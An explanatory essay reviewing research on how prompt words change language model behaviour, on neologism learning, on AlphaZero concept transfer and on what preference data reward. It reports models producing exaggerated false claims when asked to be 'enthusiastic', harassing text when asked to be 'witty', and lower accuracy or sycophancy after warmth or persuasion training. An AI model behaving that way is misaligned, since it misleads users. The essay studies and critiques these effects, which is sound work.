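For the other thesaurus, Jones and colleagues recruited ten workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, using a test to screen out people who answered at random or with AI. A typical question described asking someone to make a text clearer and getting back one that was more existential, and the worker said whether that change was expected, unexpected or neither. Three workers judged each pair of words, and the researchers kept a verdict only when all three agreed. Labelling all 27,084 pairs would have cost too much, so the workers labelled only the 1,260 that the models' thesauruses listed as similar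 or dissimilar, since the rest were neutral and could not produce a conflict.

The model's thesaurus can conflict with people's expectations in two ways. In an *unexpected side effect*, the thesaurus lists two words as similar, but people would not expect a request for one to produce the other, as when a request for a "light-hearted" text produces an insulting one. In an *inadequate update*, the thesaurus lists two words as dissimilar, but people would expect a request for one to produce the other, as when a request for a "thorough" text fails to produce a detailed one.

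The researchers tested these predictions on new prompts. To check whether "witty" makes text more "harassing", they had the model produce one output with "witty" and one without it for each of 100 prompts. GPT-4 then read the two in random order and picked the more harassing one. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the prediction held, with ties counted as failures. For the baseline, the researchers drew pairs from the human thesaurus alone.

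They did this for two tasks. In the first, the model edited its answers to ethical questions. In the second, it wrote blog posts, memos, letters and similar pieces. The table gives average success rates with the human thesaurus. Each side-effect figure covers 30 pairs.

| Model and task | Side effects, TED | Side effects, baseline | Inadequate updates, TED | Inadequate updates, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
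| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6% | 43.2% | 61.5% (2 pairs) | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% (3 pairs) | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0% | 44.0% | 30.4% (11 pairs) | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5% | 36.6% | 29.8% (11 pairs) | 6.6% |

If a word had no effect on a quality, GPT-4 would pick the output written with it about half the time, or a little less because of ties. The baseline side effects are near or below that level and TED's are well above it, so the gradients do carry information about what the models will do. For 57% of Llama's pairs on each task the success rate was at least 90%, compared with 7% of baseline pairs in editing and 10% in writing. (The paper's introduction gives 23% for Llama's writing. Its tables show that this figure belongs to editing, and to a cheaper thesaurus that GPT-4 made in place of the human one.)

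The results for inadequate updates are much less convincing. A prediction succeeds here if the word makes the output show less of the expected quality, but more than two-thirds of Mistral's edits moved the text the way people expected. Nine of Mistral's eleven pairs on each task involve the word "formal". For instance, TED predicted that asking Mistral for "scholarly" writing would not make it more formal, but GPT-4 found it more formal 99 times out of 100. The model behaved normally, so the problem was probably in the vector for "formal". Llama's 61.5% rests on two pairs. In one of them, edits for accuracy made answers less "streamlined", which few users would mind.

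### From a constitution to a training set

The editing task imitates a step in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model edits its own answers to fit a list of principles and developers then train the model on the edits. Because of that training, a side effect of one word in the list could persist in the trained model. To make the test realistic, Jones and colleagues took 27 of their 210 editing phrases from the constitution Anthropic had published for its model Claude.

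Some of these phrases had unwelcome effects. When Mistral edited answers to support the "value of freedom", GPT-4 rated the result more manipulative in 85% of cases and more unethical in 63%. TED also predicted that edits to support the "value of equality" or "discourage cruelty" would make Mistral's answers more unethical, but they made the answers less unethical about six times as often as more unethical. The study shows one way such a list could go wrong, but it did not test Claude, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's did.

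### An enthusiastic article about a telescope

In the best-known result, from the writing task, GPT-4 judged Llama's "enthusiastic" pieces more "dishonest" than the plain versions 97% of the time.

One of the pieces was an article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings. The plain version soberly describes the telescope's launch and first images. The enthusiastic one opens by promising to blow the reader's mind. It then says the telescope has detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a major breakthrough that "could be a sign of past or present life". Astronomers had known about water vapour on Mars for decades, and the article is wrong to present it as a new discovery and a possible sign of life.

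A reader who wanted a lively article about real findings would be right to feel misled. But "dishonest" is a strong word for it, because it usually implies that the writer knows the claims are false. Llama may have represented the breakthrough as real, in which case the article is mistaken but not a lie. The study compared finished texts, not the model's activations, so its results don't show whether it did.

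The instruction was also stronger than the headline suggests, because the prompt told the model to make the article *maximally* enthusiastic. A human copywriter with the same brief might well have written about a breakthrough too.

### What the comparisons measure

GPT-4 reported which of two texts had more of a quality, but not how much either text had. If every enthusiastic article contained one small exaggeration and every plain article none, the success rate could be 100% even though most readers would call all the articles honest. A rate of 97% therefore shows a very consistent difference, but the difference could be slight.

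Some of the published examples suggest that GPT-4 judged one text more hateful or harmful than another on slight grounds. Mistral wrote a "humorous" essay on the return of traditional farming, with jokes about Grandpa's old-school methods, and GPT-4 judged it more hateful than the plain essay. It also judged a "quirky" piece by Llama, which warns that "Your Toaster is Watching You", to be more harmful than a plain article about data privacy. GPT-4 could decline to choose and often did, which is a reason to take its other verdicts a little more seriously. Among Mistral's edits, it judged the "witty" version more harassing in 78% of cases and the plain version in 1%, and saw no difference in 21%.

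The researchers checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on 200 comparisons. On the three-quarters where all three human annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched them 97% of the time. Over all 200, it matched the majority in 84% of cases, while individual annotators matched it in 91%. People also confirmed the predicted failures more often than GPT-4 did, 97% of the time against 86%, so relying on GPT-4 did not inflate the results. However, the 200 comparisons covered only two pairs of words, and the researchers told annotators that they shouldn't need to read a whole article. A quick impression may be enough to judge "unpleasant", one of the qualities they rated, but judging "dishonest" requires checking the facts.

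The 30 pairs behind the averages are also less varied than their number suggests. In Llama's edits, 21 of the 30 side effects from the human thesaurus come from two words, "humorous" and "quirky". All the answers being edited also defend something questionable. In one example, Mistral wittily explains why a company may use prison labour to save money. The joke is offensive largely because of its subject, and "witty" might have no such effect on an answer about gardening. The effect also appears in the farming essay and other pieces from the writing task, so it isn't confined to grim subjects, but the success rates for "harassing" are lower there. Mistral's "witty" writing was more harassing in only 35% of cases, with ties in the other 65%.

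### Whether the side effect belongs to the word

TED counts a side effect as a failure only if the human thesaurus recorded it as unexpected. The instructions for the thesaurus told workers to choose "unexpected" whenever a change "makes the text worse (insulting, angry, hateful)", so a worker who knew that comedy often offends would still have had to mark "humorous" and "offensive" as unexpected. The labels therefore mix what people predict with what they would want. A user who asks for a funny text cares mostly about getting what they want, but calling the result a misunderstanding of the word requires knowing what people predict.

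A further weakness is that both headline pairs ("enthusiastic" with "dishonest" and "witty" with "harassing") appear among the failures from GPT-4's thesaurus, but neither appears among those the researchers sampled from the human thesaurus. The human list does contain similar cases. For example, Llama's enthusiastic writing was more "obnoxious" 99% of the time, though it was more "unpleasant" only 57% of the time, which is close to no effect.

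For humour, there is evidence that the side effect comes partly from people. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters write punchlines for jokes from Reddit. They scored the results with a model trained to predict how many votes Reddit's users would give a joke. In individual models, stereotyped jokes scored up to 10% higher than others and toxic ones up to 20% higher. In a separate set of satirical headlines that people had rated, stereotypes were up to 10% more common among the ones people found funny. These results suggest that a model can learn the link between "funny" and "offensive" from what people laugh at. They don't show how common the problem is in ordinary requests, because the openings came from jokes that originally had stereotyped punchlines, which made such endings likely.

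The same may be true of "enthusiastic". Advertisements, press releases and fan sites are enthusiastic, and they exaggerate. If Llama learned the word from them, its article on the telescope follows common usage, and the mismatch is between how people write enthusiastic text and what they want when they ask for it. As with the dishes and strawberries, exaggeration would be a stand-in for what the user wanted, in this case energy. Nobody has tested this directly for "enthusiastic", but one way would be to ask people to write maximally enthusiastic articles and check the facts in those too.

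### Other words and newer models

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small models, and both were old by 2026. In the closest later test, *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked out 12 words that developers often put in prompts, such as "friendly", "expert" and "concise". The 12 do not include "enthusiastic" or "witty". The researchers then compared replies from Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini with and without each word, using milder requests of the form "Please be concise in your response".

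Asking for one quality again changed others. Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, rated the concise replies more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in only 23.2%. In everyday conversation, asking Qwen3-8B to be "engaging" made its replies less impartial. But GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects in task-oriented conversations, which is some evidence that stronger models separate these qualities better. The judge was one of the small models being tested. It also made the same kind of comparison as GPT-4 did for TED, so slight differences could again produce lopsided results.

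Cho and colleagues also found asymmetric effects. Asking for "expert" replies made them more efficient, while asking for "efficient" replies made them less expert. TED's thesaurus cannot represent this asymmetry, because the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Studies that count factual errors avoid the problem with comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on replies that another model had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and facts unchanged. The trained models' error rate on questions with known answers still rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Training three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations did not have this effect, so the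 cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training.

That experiment changed the models, whereas operational semantics concerns a word in a prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the prompt instead, accuracy fell less, and less consistently across models and tasks. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also reports that the effects of a prompted tone vary by model family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from human conversation, where people soften hard truths to be kind.

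Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of "persuasive", another of TED's words. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 19 models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Prompting made the models up to 27% more persuasive, and further training up to 51%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. This is the best support for the general idea behind the telescope example, because the study measured both the intended effect and the side effect without asking a judge which of two texts seemed worse.

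A user who notices a side effect can try naming the missing quality. Cho and colleagues tried this with five pairs of words. The percentages show how often the judge preferred the styled reply to the neutral one on each quality, first with only the original word in the prompt and then with both words.

| Original word | Quality it had reduced | Reduced quality, one word → both | Original quality, one word → both |
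|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 28% → 71% | 81% → 48% |
| Efficient | Helpful | 29% → 95% | 53% → 39% |
| Curious | Empathetic | 44% → 88% | 82% → 93% |
| Engaging | Impartial | 30% → 48% | 98% → 99% |
| Polite | Efficient | 44% → 64% | 70% → 98% |

Adding the second word strengthened the quality it named in all five pairs, and in three of them it did not weaken the first quality. The model can produce both qualities together in those three pairs, which is evidence against its having merged them. "Concise" and "expert" did conflict, perhaps because showing expertise takes space. Adding a steering vector for the missing quality had similar results but weakened "concise" further, to 37%.

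Jones and colleagues suggest asking for "energetic" writing instead of "enthusiastic" writing, or training the model on examples that are both enthusiastic and honest. An easier first step would be to ask for an article that is enthusiastic and accurate, then check its claims about Mars.

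## "Brief": new words for a model, and the synonyms it offers

If asking a model to be "enthusiastic" also makes it exaggerate, a user can add another ordinary word, such as "accurate". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words instead, because a familiar word can hide how a machine's concept differs from a person's. One example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Had it been named something like "sentiment-M", with M for "machine", readers would have been more likely to ask how it differs from human sentiment.

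### Objections to coining words

One objection is that people can't understand a new word until someone explains it in old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, but reply that a name is a first step and helps most with concepts slightly beyond what the learner already understands. Chess players, for example, developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing many games together, and can now use them to discuss new games quickly.

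Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can replace any missing word. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may always be possible. But without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim, that we *can't* understand AI with the words we have.

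Some researchers would rather have a complete map of a network's circuits than any vocabulary for describing it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and that the map was not enough to understand it.

### Training one word in a frozen model

A language model starts processing each token from its *embedding*, a list of numbers stored for every token in the vocabulary. *Neologism learning* adds a token for a new word and trains only that token's embedding, so the model's output doesn't change when the new word isn't in the prompt.

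Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, applied this to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. For a word meaning "short", the procedure runs like this:

1. A stronger model answers 700 varied questions, three times each, with the added instruction "Be as concise as possible."
2. The researchers pair each concise answer with an ordinary one.
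3. They replace the instruction with "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. Gemma receives the token's embedding but not its spelling.
4. They start the embedding at that of an existing word, here "accurate", and adjust it until Gemma favours the concise answers.

The loss resembles the one for reward models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the same method on Mistral 7B, where a new word has 4,096 numbers to train. With its terms regrouped, their loss is

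L = −log σ(β[G(c) − G(r)]) − log σ(βG(c))

Here c is the concise answer and r the ordinary one. G is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, and β, which they set to 0.2, controls how strongly the loss responds. The first term falls as the concise answer becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. It can also fall when both answers become less likely, if the ordinary one drops more, so the second term rewards making the concise answer more likely. An embedding that changes neither log-probability has a loss of 1.39. If it raises the concise answer's by 10 and lowers the ordinary one's by 5, the loss falls to 0.18.

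The examples can come from the model's own scores instead of a human instruction. In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word for what Gemma treats as good by contrasting the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this new sense, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The lowest-scoring answers were often refusals, so the word had picked up part of what the scores measured. The overall effect was modest, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale and "extremely not good" ones averaging 3.2.

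Later work extends the method. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) train new words for skills. The forum post *We're talking past our models* describes a new word for a steering vector, meant to let the model say what the vector represents.

### "Give me a lack answer"

Since a trained word can appear in ordinary sentences, researchers can ask the model what it means. Hewitt and colleagues call the reply a *self-verbalization*. Gemma's training included examples of each word's use but no definitions, so the reply could easily be made up. They check it by *plug-in evaluation*, replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's own synonym or description and measuring whether the output changes in the same way.

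The idea came from an informal experiment with a word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its list included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". The researchers had wanted a word like "short" or "concise", and they first took "lack" for a negative result, according to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*.

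Hewitt and colleagues tested the word by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, which cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also shortened the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models.

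In the main experiments Gemma also listed "record" as a synonym for its single-sentence word, but asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, so the form of the request alone doesn't explain the effect. "Lack" is only a partial synonym, because the trained word itself brought replies down to about two sentences. The blog post argues that "lack" still describes the word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. The training answers were terse as well as one sentence long, and the researchers' English label covers only the length.

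The synonym may not really be "machine-only". The researchers based that label on their own sense of the word, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. According to Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the version published in 2026, the phrase also cut GPT-5's replies from 29 sentences to 5.5, and GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". It may have treated "lack" as a variant of that word, as a person who suspected a typing error could.

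### Seven trained words

The main experiments cover seven kinds of answer. Hewitt and colleagues tested each trained word on 100 new questions, and counted words or sentences or had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the replies from 1 to 10. They report the results as

gap closed = (new score − Gemma's usual score) / (score of the training examples − Gemma's usual score)

At 0% the prompt makes no difference, and at 100% the replies show the quality as strongly as the training examples do. For short answers, 105% corresponds to about 55 words.

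| Kind of answer | Gemma's usual score → training examples | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 → 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | "detailed", −1% |
| Short | 787 → 90 words | 105% | 110% | "exact", 36% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 → 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Uses "like" a lot | 0.3% → 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | "solitary", 2% |
| Flattering | 1.6 → 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | "unmatched", 17% |
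| Refusing | 1.3 → 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | "ineffective", 23% |
| Wrong | 1.3 → 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | "small", 13% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

(The raw word counts put "detailed" at −6%, which would barely change the average.)

The new words control Gemma well, except for "long", which produced answers of about 1,040 words, far short of the 1,512 in the examples. The word may not be the problem, because Gemma did hardly better with a description instructing it to be exhaustive. Gemma may have trouble writing at that length.

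The synonyms did much worse than the new words. Even the best synonym for each word closed only 39% of the gap on average.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The long descriptions seem far more reliable, at 83%. To produce them, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and supplied the start of each reply, such as "Ok, ~wrong responses are characterized by". Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the replies into a single instruction.

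The instruction for "wrong" closed 127% of the gap, the highest figure in the table. But it tells the model to answer with a random word or string of characters, and allows it to refuse, whereas the training examples came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The score is high because random characters count as a wrong answer, but a developer who relied on the description would misunderstand what the examples had in common. Plug-in evaluation measures one quality at a time, and a description can raise that quality without accurately describing the examples.

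Gemma's account also varied with the question. One reply described "wrong" responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt." Another included a promise to be friendly, helpful and as clear as possible.

Gemini may have learned as much from the style of these replies as from their content. While answering questions about the flattery word, Gemma flattered the questioner. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar with "like", since Gemma's replies were full of the word and Gemini's instruction recommends it as a filler. The 83% therefore reflects both Gemma's ability to explain itself and what a stronger model could infer from its behavior.

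Some of the synonyms simply reflect the embedding that the new word started from. Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" for the word that made it use "like" a lot. The researchers had started that word from the embedding of "single". Training changed the embedding enough to fill the replies with "like", but the synonyms still fit the starting point. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma gave it the synonyms "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closes 27% of the gap for short answers, so a synonym left over from the starting point can still do fairly well in plug-in evaluation.

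Park and colleagues started their new word for short answers from "general", but Mistral gave ordinary synonyms for short, including "brief" and "succinct". So a model's synonyms do not always reflect the starting word. Park and colleagues did not report using those synonyms in prompts in place of the new word. Their other new word, for answers suited to young children, led Mistral to invent terms such as "Poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, something Hewitt and colleagues had prevented Gemma from doing.

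A model's account of a word is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Gemma gave a false Greek etymology, but one of the synonyms it offered with it worked. Its description of "wrong" passed the test even though it didn't describe the examples accurately. A reader could not have discovered this from the wording alone in either case.

### When old words are enough

These experiments also bear on the objection that a description in ordinary English would be enough. For short answers, Park and colleagues' new word closed 95.5% of the gap, and the English instruction they had used to create the training examples closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the English instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap against 69.2% for the new word.

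Examples in the prompt can also work. Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples for a made-up word into the prompt, without training anything, and tested five of the seven kinds of answer. Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%. A new embedding therefore seems to help a small model more than a strong one.

English was bound to do well in these tests, because every concept in them began as an English instruction. A fairer test needs a quality that English has no short name for. Hewitt and colleagues tried "likely", which means that a stronger Gemini model gives the answer a higher average probability than a reference answer. They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. When they asked for "likely" answers, the trained word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for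 five examples in the prompt. When they asked for all three qualities at once, the combined score was 0.48 for the trained words and 0.39 for the examples.

This is the study's best evidence that a new word can add something. But 63% of the answers to "likely" alone were also short, so brevity could explain part of the success. Hewitt and colleagues reply that when they asked for "likely" answers with more numbers, only 4% were short. However, the success rate for "likely" also fell, to 24%. The study compared the new word with examples in a small model's prompt rather than with a careful English description, so the objection is still open.

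The argument from "houseboat" depends on new words combining well, and so far they do so only moderately. When Hewitt and colleagues trained each word in a single sentence pattern, prompts with two of the words closed 52% of the gap. Training in several patterns raised this to 76%. Park and colleagues' two words combined less well. With both in the prompt, answers stayed fairly short, but the share of the gap closed for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

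### Chess concepts without a name

"Likely" has a definition, but a network may also use concepts that nobody can define, and Kim's diagram has a region for these. An earlier chess paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that many human concepts can be read from the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack.

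They had no labelled examples to start from, so they used AlphaZero's own choices:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was clearly stronger, so these positions probably involve something that the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with inferior sequences it had considered. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse sequences.
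3. They found other positions that fit the vector and used them to teach an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They kept a vector only if this student then improved on positions it had not seen. This stage, including the search for a suitable student, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector better from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

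The last step tests novelty indirectly. It can show that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but grandmasters may know an idea and avoid it because it is risky or hard to play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

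| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. In one continuation White can then give up the queen for a lasting advantage, a sacrifice that loses without the pawn advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

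Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than it appears. The scores might also understate what the players learned. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

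None of this teaching used names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe one concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, as Gemma learned its new words. That supports the view that people can learn some of a machine's concepts, but weakens the case that they need new words to do so.

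The players may instead have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it is less likely for players at this level, who search for unusual ideas anyway. As a control for the machine student, they trained a second one on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The grandmasters had no such comparison group. A second group of players could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test.

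## "Better": what raters' choices reward and what raters say about them

Hewitt and colleagues knew what each of their new words was supposed to mean because they had chosen the instruction behind the examples. Preference data rarely record why a rater chose an answer, so a reward model has to infer the reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a model fitted only to the choice has no basis for favoring that explanation.

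Researchers can look for the reasons in the choices themselves, or they can ask the raters.

### Turning choices into a list of features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyse the choices. They did not want to start from words such as "polite" or "concise", because then they could find only what they already suspected. Instead they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few items on a list that it also learns:

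x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Here x is the vector to rebuild, each f is the vector of one *feature*, and each z is the strength of that feature in x. Training adjusts the features to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original. No one specifies the features in advance. Limiting how many the network can use at once tends to make them describable. A network that could use the whole list every time could rebuild x even if each feature were a jumble of patterns, but a network that can use only four does better when each feature captures one common pattern.

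Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations, with tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues needed only 32, because they trained theirs on the differences between pairs of answers:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector that reflects its meaning, converts each answer into 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract answer B's numbers from answer A's.
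2. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences, using about four features per pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what sets the two answers apart. It makes five attempts, each with different pairs.
4. Another language model takes each description and judges which answer it fits better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the best description if these verdicts correlate significantly with the feature's values.
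5. A regression estimates how the feature relates to raters' choices when the difference in length stays fixed.

The regression in step 5 is

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. If β were 0.5, raising z by one standard deviation would turn an even choice into 62 to 38. Movva and colleagues mostly report the result as a change in *win rate*: how many percentage points A's predicted chance of winning rises when A has more of the feature instead of B.

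They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features got a description that passed step 4. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data that doesn't enforce sparsity, only 4.9 passed. The length of the list depends on how many features they chose to use, though, so it isn't a finding about raters. On one dataset, 32 features yielded 24 distinct, describable ones, and 128 features yielded 72.

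### What the answers allow raters to show

Steps 1 to 4 find the ways in which the paired answers differ, without using the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call these differences *measurable preferences*. If both answers always use bullet points, raters can't show a preference for paragraphs. *Expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which answer raters chose.

Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the resulting features were quite different. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ in content, such as whether they are optimistic or critical. The developers had therefore settled much of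 what "better" could mean in each dataset before raters read any answers.

Movva and colleagues compared the features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data to see how much of the raters' choices the features explain. Over five datasets, the features had an average AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5. The features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on each dataset, which is a lot for about four features per pair. The share varied widely, from 93% on Chatbot Arena to only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Some of the gap on HH-RLHF may depend on how well an answer fits its prompt, which the method leaves out. Adding combinations of prompt and answer to a predictor based on the full embeddings raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

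### The same word, opposite choices

The expressed preferences conflict from one dataset to the next. All changes below are in percentage points, with length held fixed.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
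| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Makes a witty joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

Arena's raters penalized refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters penalized answers that should have been refusals. These preferences are not exact opposites, because they come from separate features fitted to separate data. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same set of qualities in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and the conflicts remained. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena users liked an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it.

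The split among these people may owe as much to their different tasks as to the meaning of "better". HH stands for "helpful and harmless", so some of those raters had another word in mind. Nobody asked Reddit's voters to compare answers, and the researchers counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as its rival. On Arena, the person judging a refusal is usually the person whose request was just refused.

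The cause of these conflicts matters little to a developer who mixes the datasets. A standard reward model gives each answer one score and cannot represent that two groups wanted different things, so conflicting preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably. Raters within a dataset also disagree. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting this one preference separately for each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by as much as 1.1 points.

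The researchers also tried to repair the Arena data. A reward model trained on it scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing would score 25%. They then swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal counted as the preferred response. The safety score rose to 46.2%, and the model's other scores stayed within the margin of error.

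That is a large effect for 1,000 labels, but 46.2% is still a poor score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 82% and 98% for eight open reward models on the same questions. Arena users who asked for unsafe content did prefer the answer that supplied it, so the researchers were overruling the users' preferences rather than correcting mistakes. This can be the right thing to do, but it replaces the users' idea of "better" with the developer's. The same relabelling also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

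### Raters' taste for length

Movva and colleagues control for length because they regard raters' preference for longer answers as already well known. They cite Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which investigated how length correlates with reward in RLHF. Without this control, features that amount to length appear among the expressed preferences.

Length is a stand-in for information, and a model that learns to favor length may pad its answers. Controlling for length does not fully separate the two, because if raters want detail and detail takes words, holding the word count fixed also removes part of the effect of detail.

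Poor labels seem to make reward correlate more strongly with length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping a random share of the labels. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information about what raters wanted, yet the correlation was 0.39. (Wu writes one figure as r and the other as ρ, so they may be different kinds of correlation.) A developer might not notice a smaller decline in label quality, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

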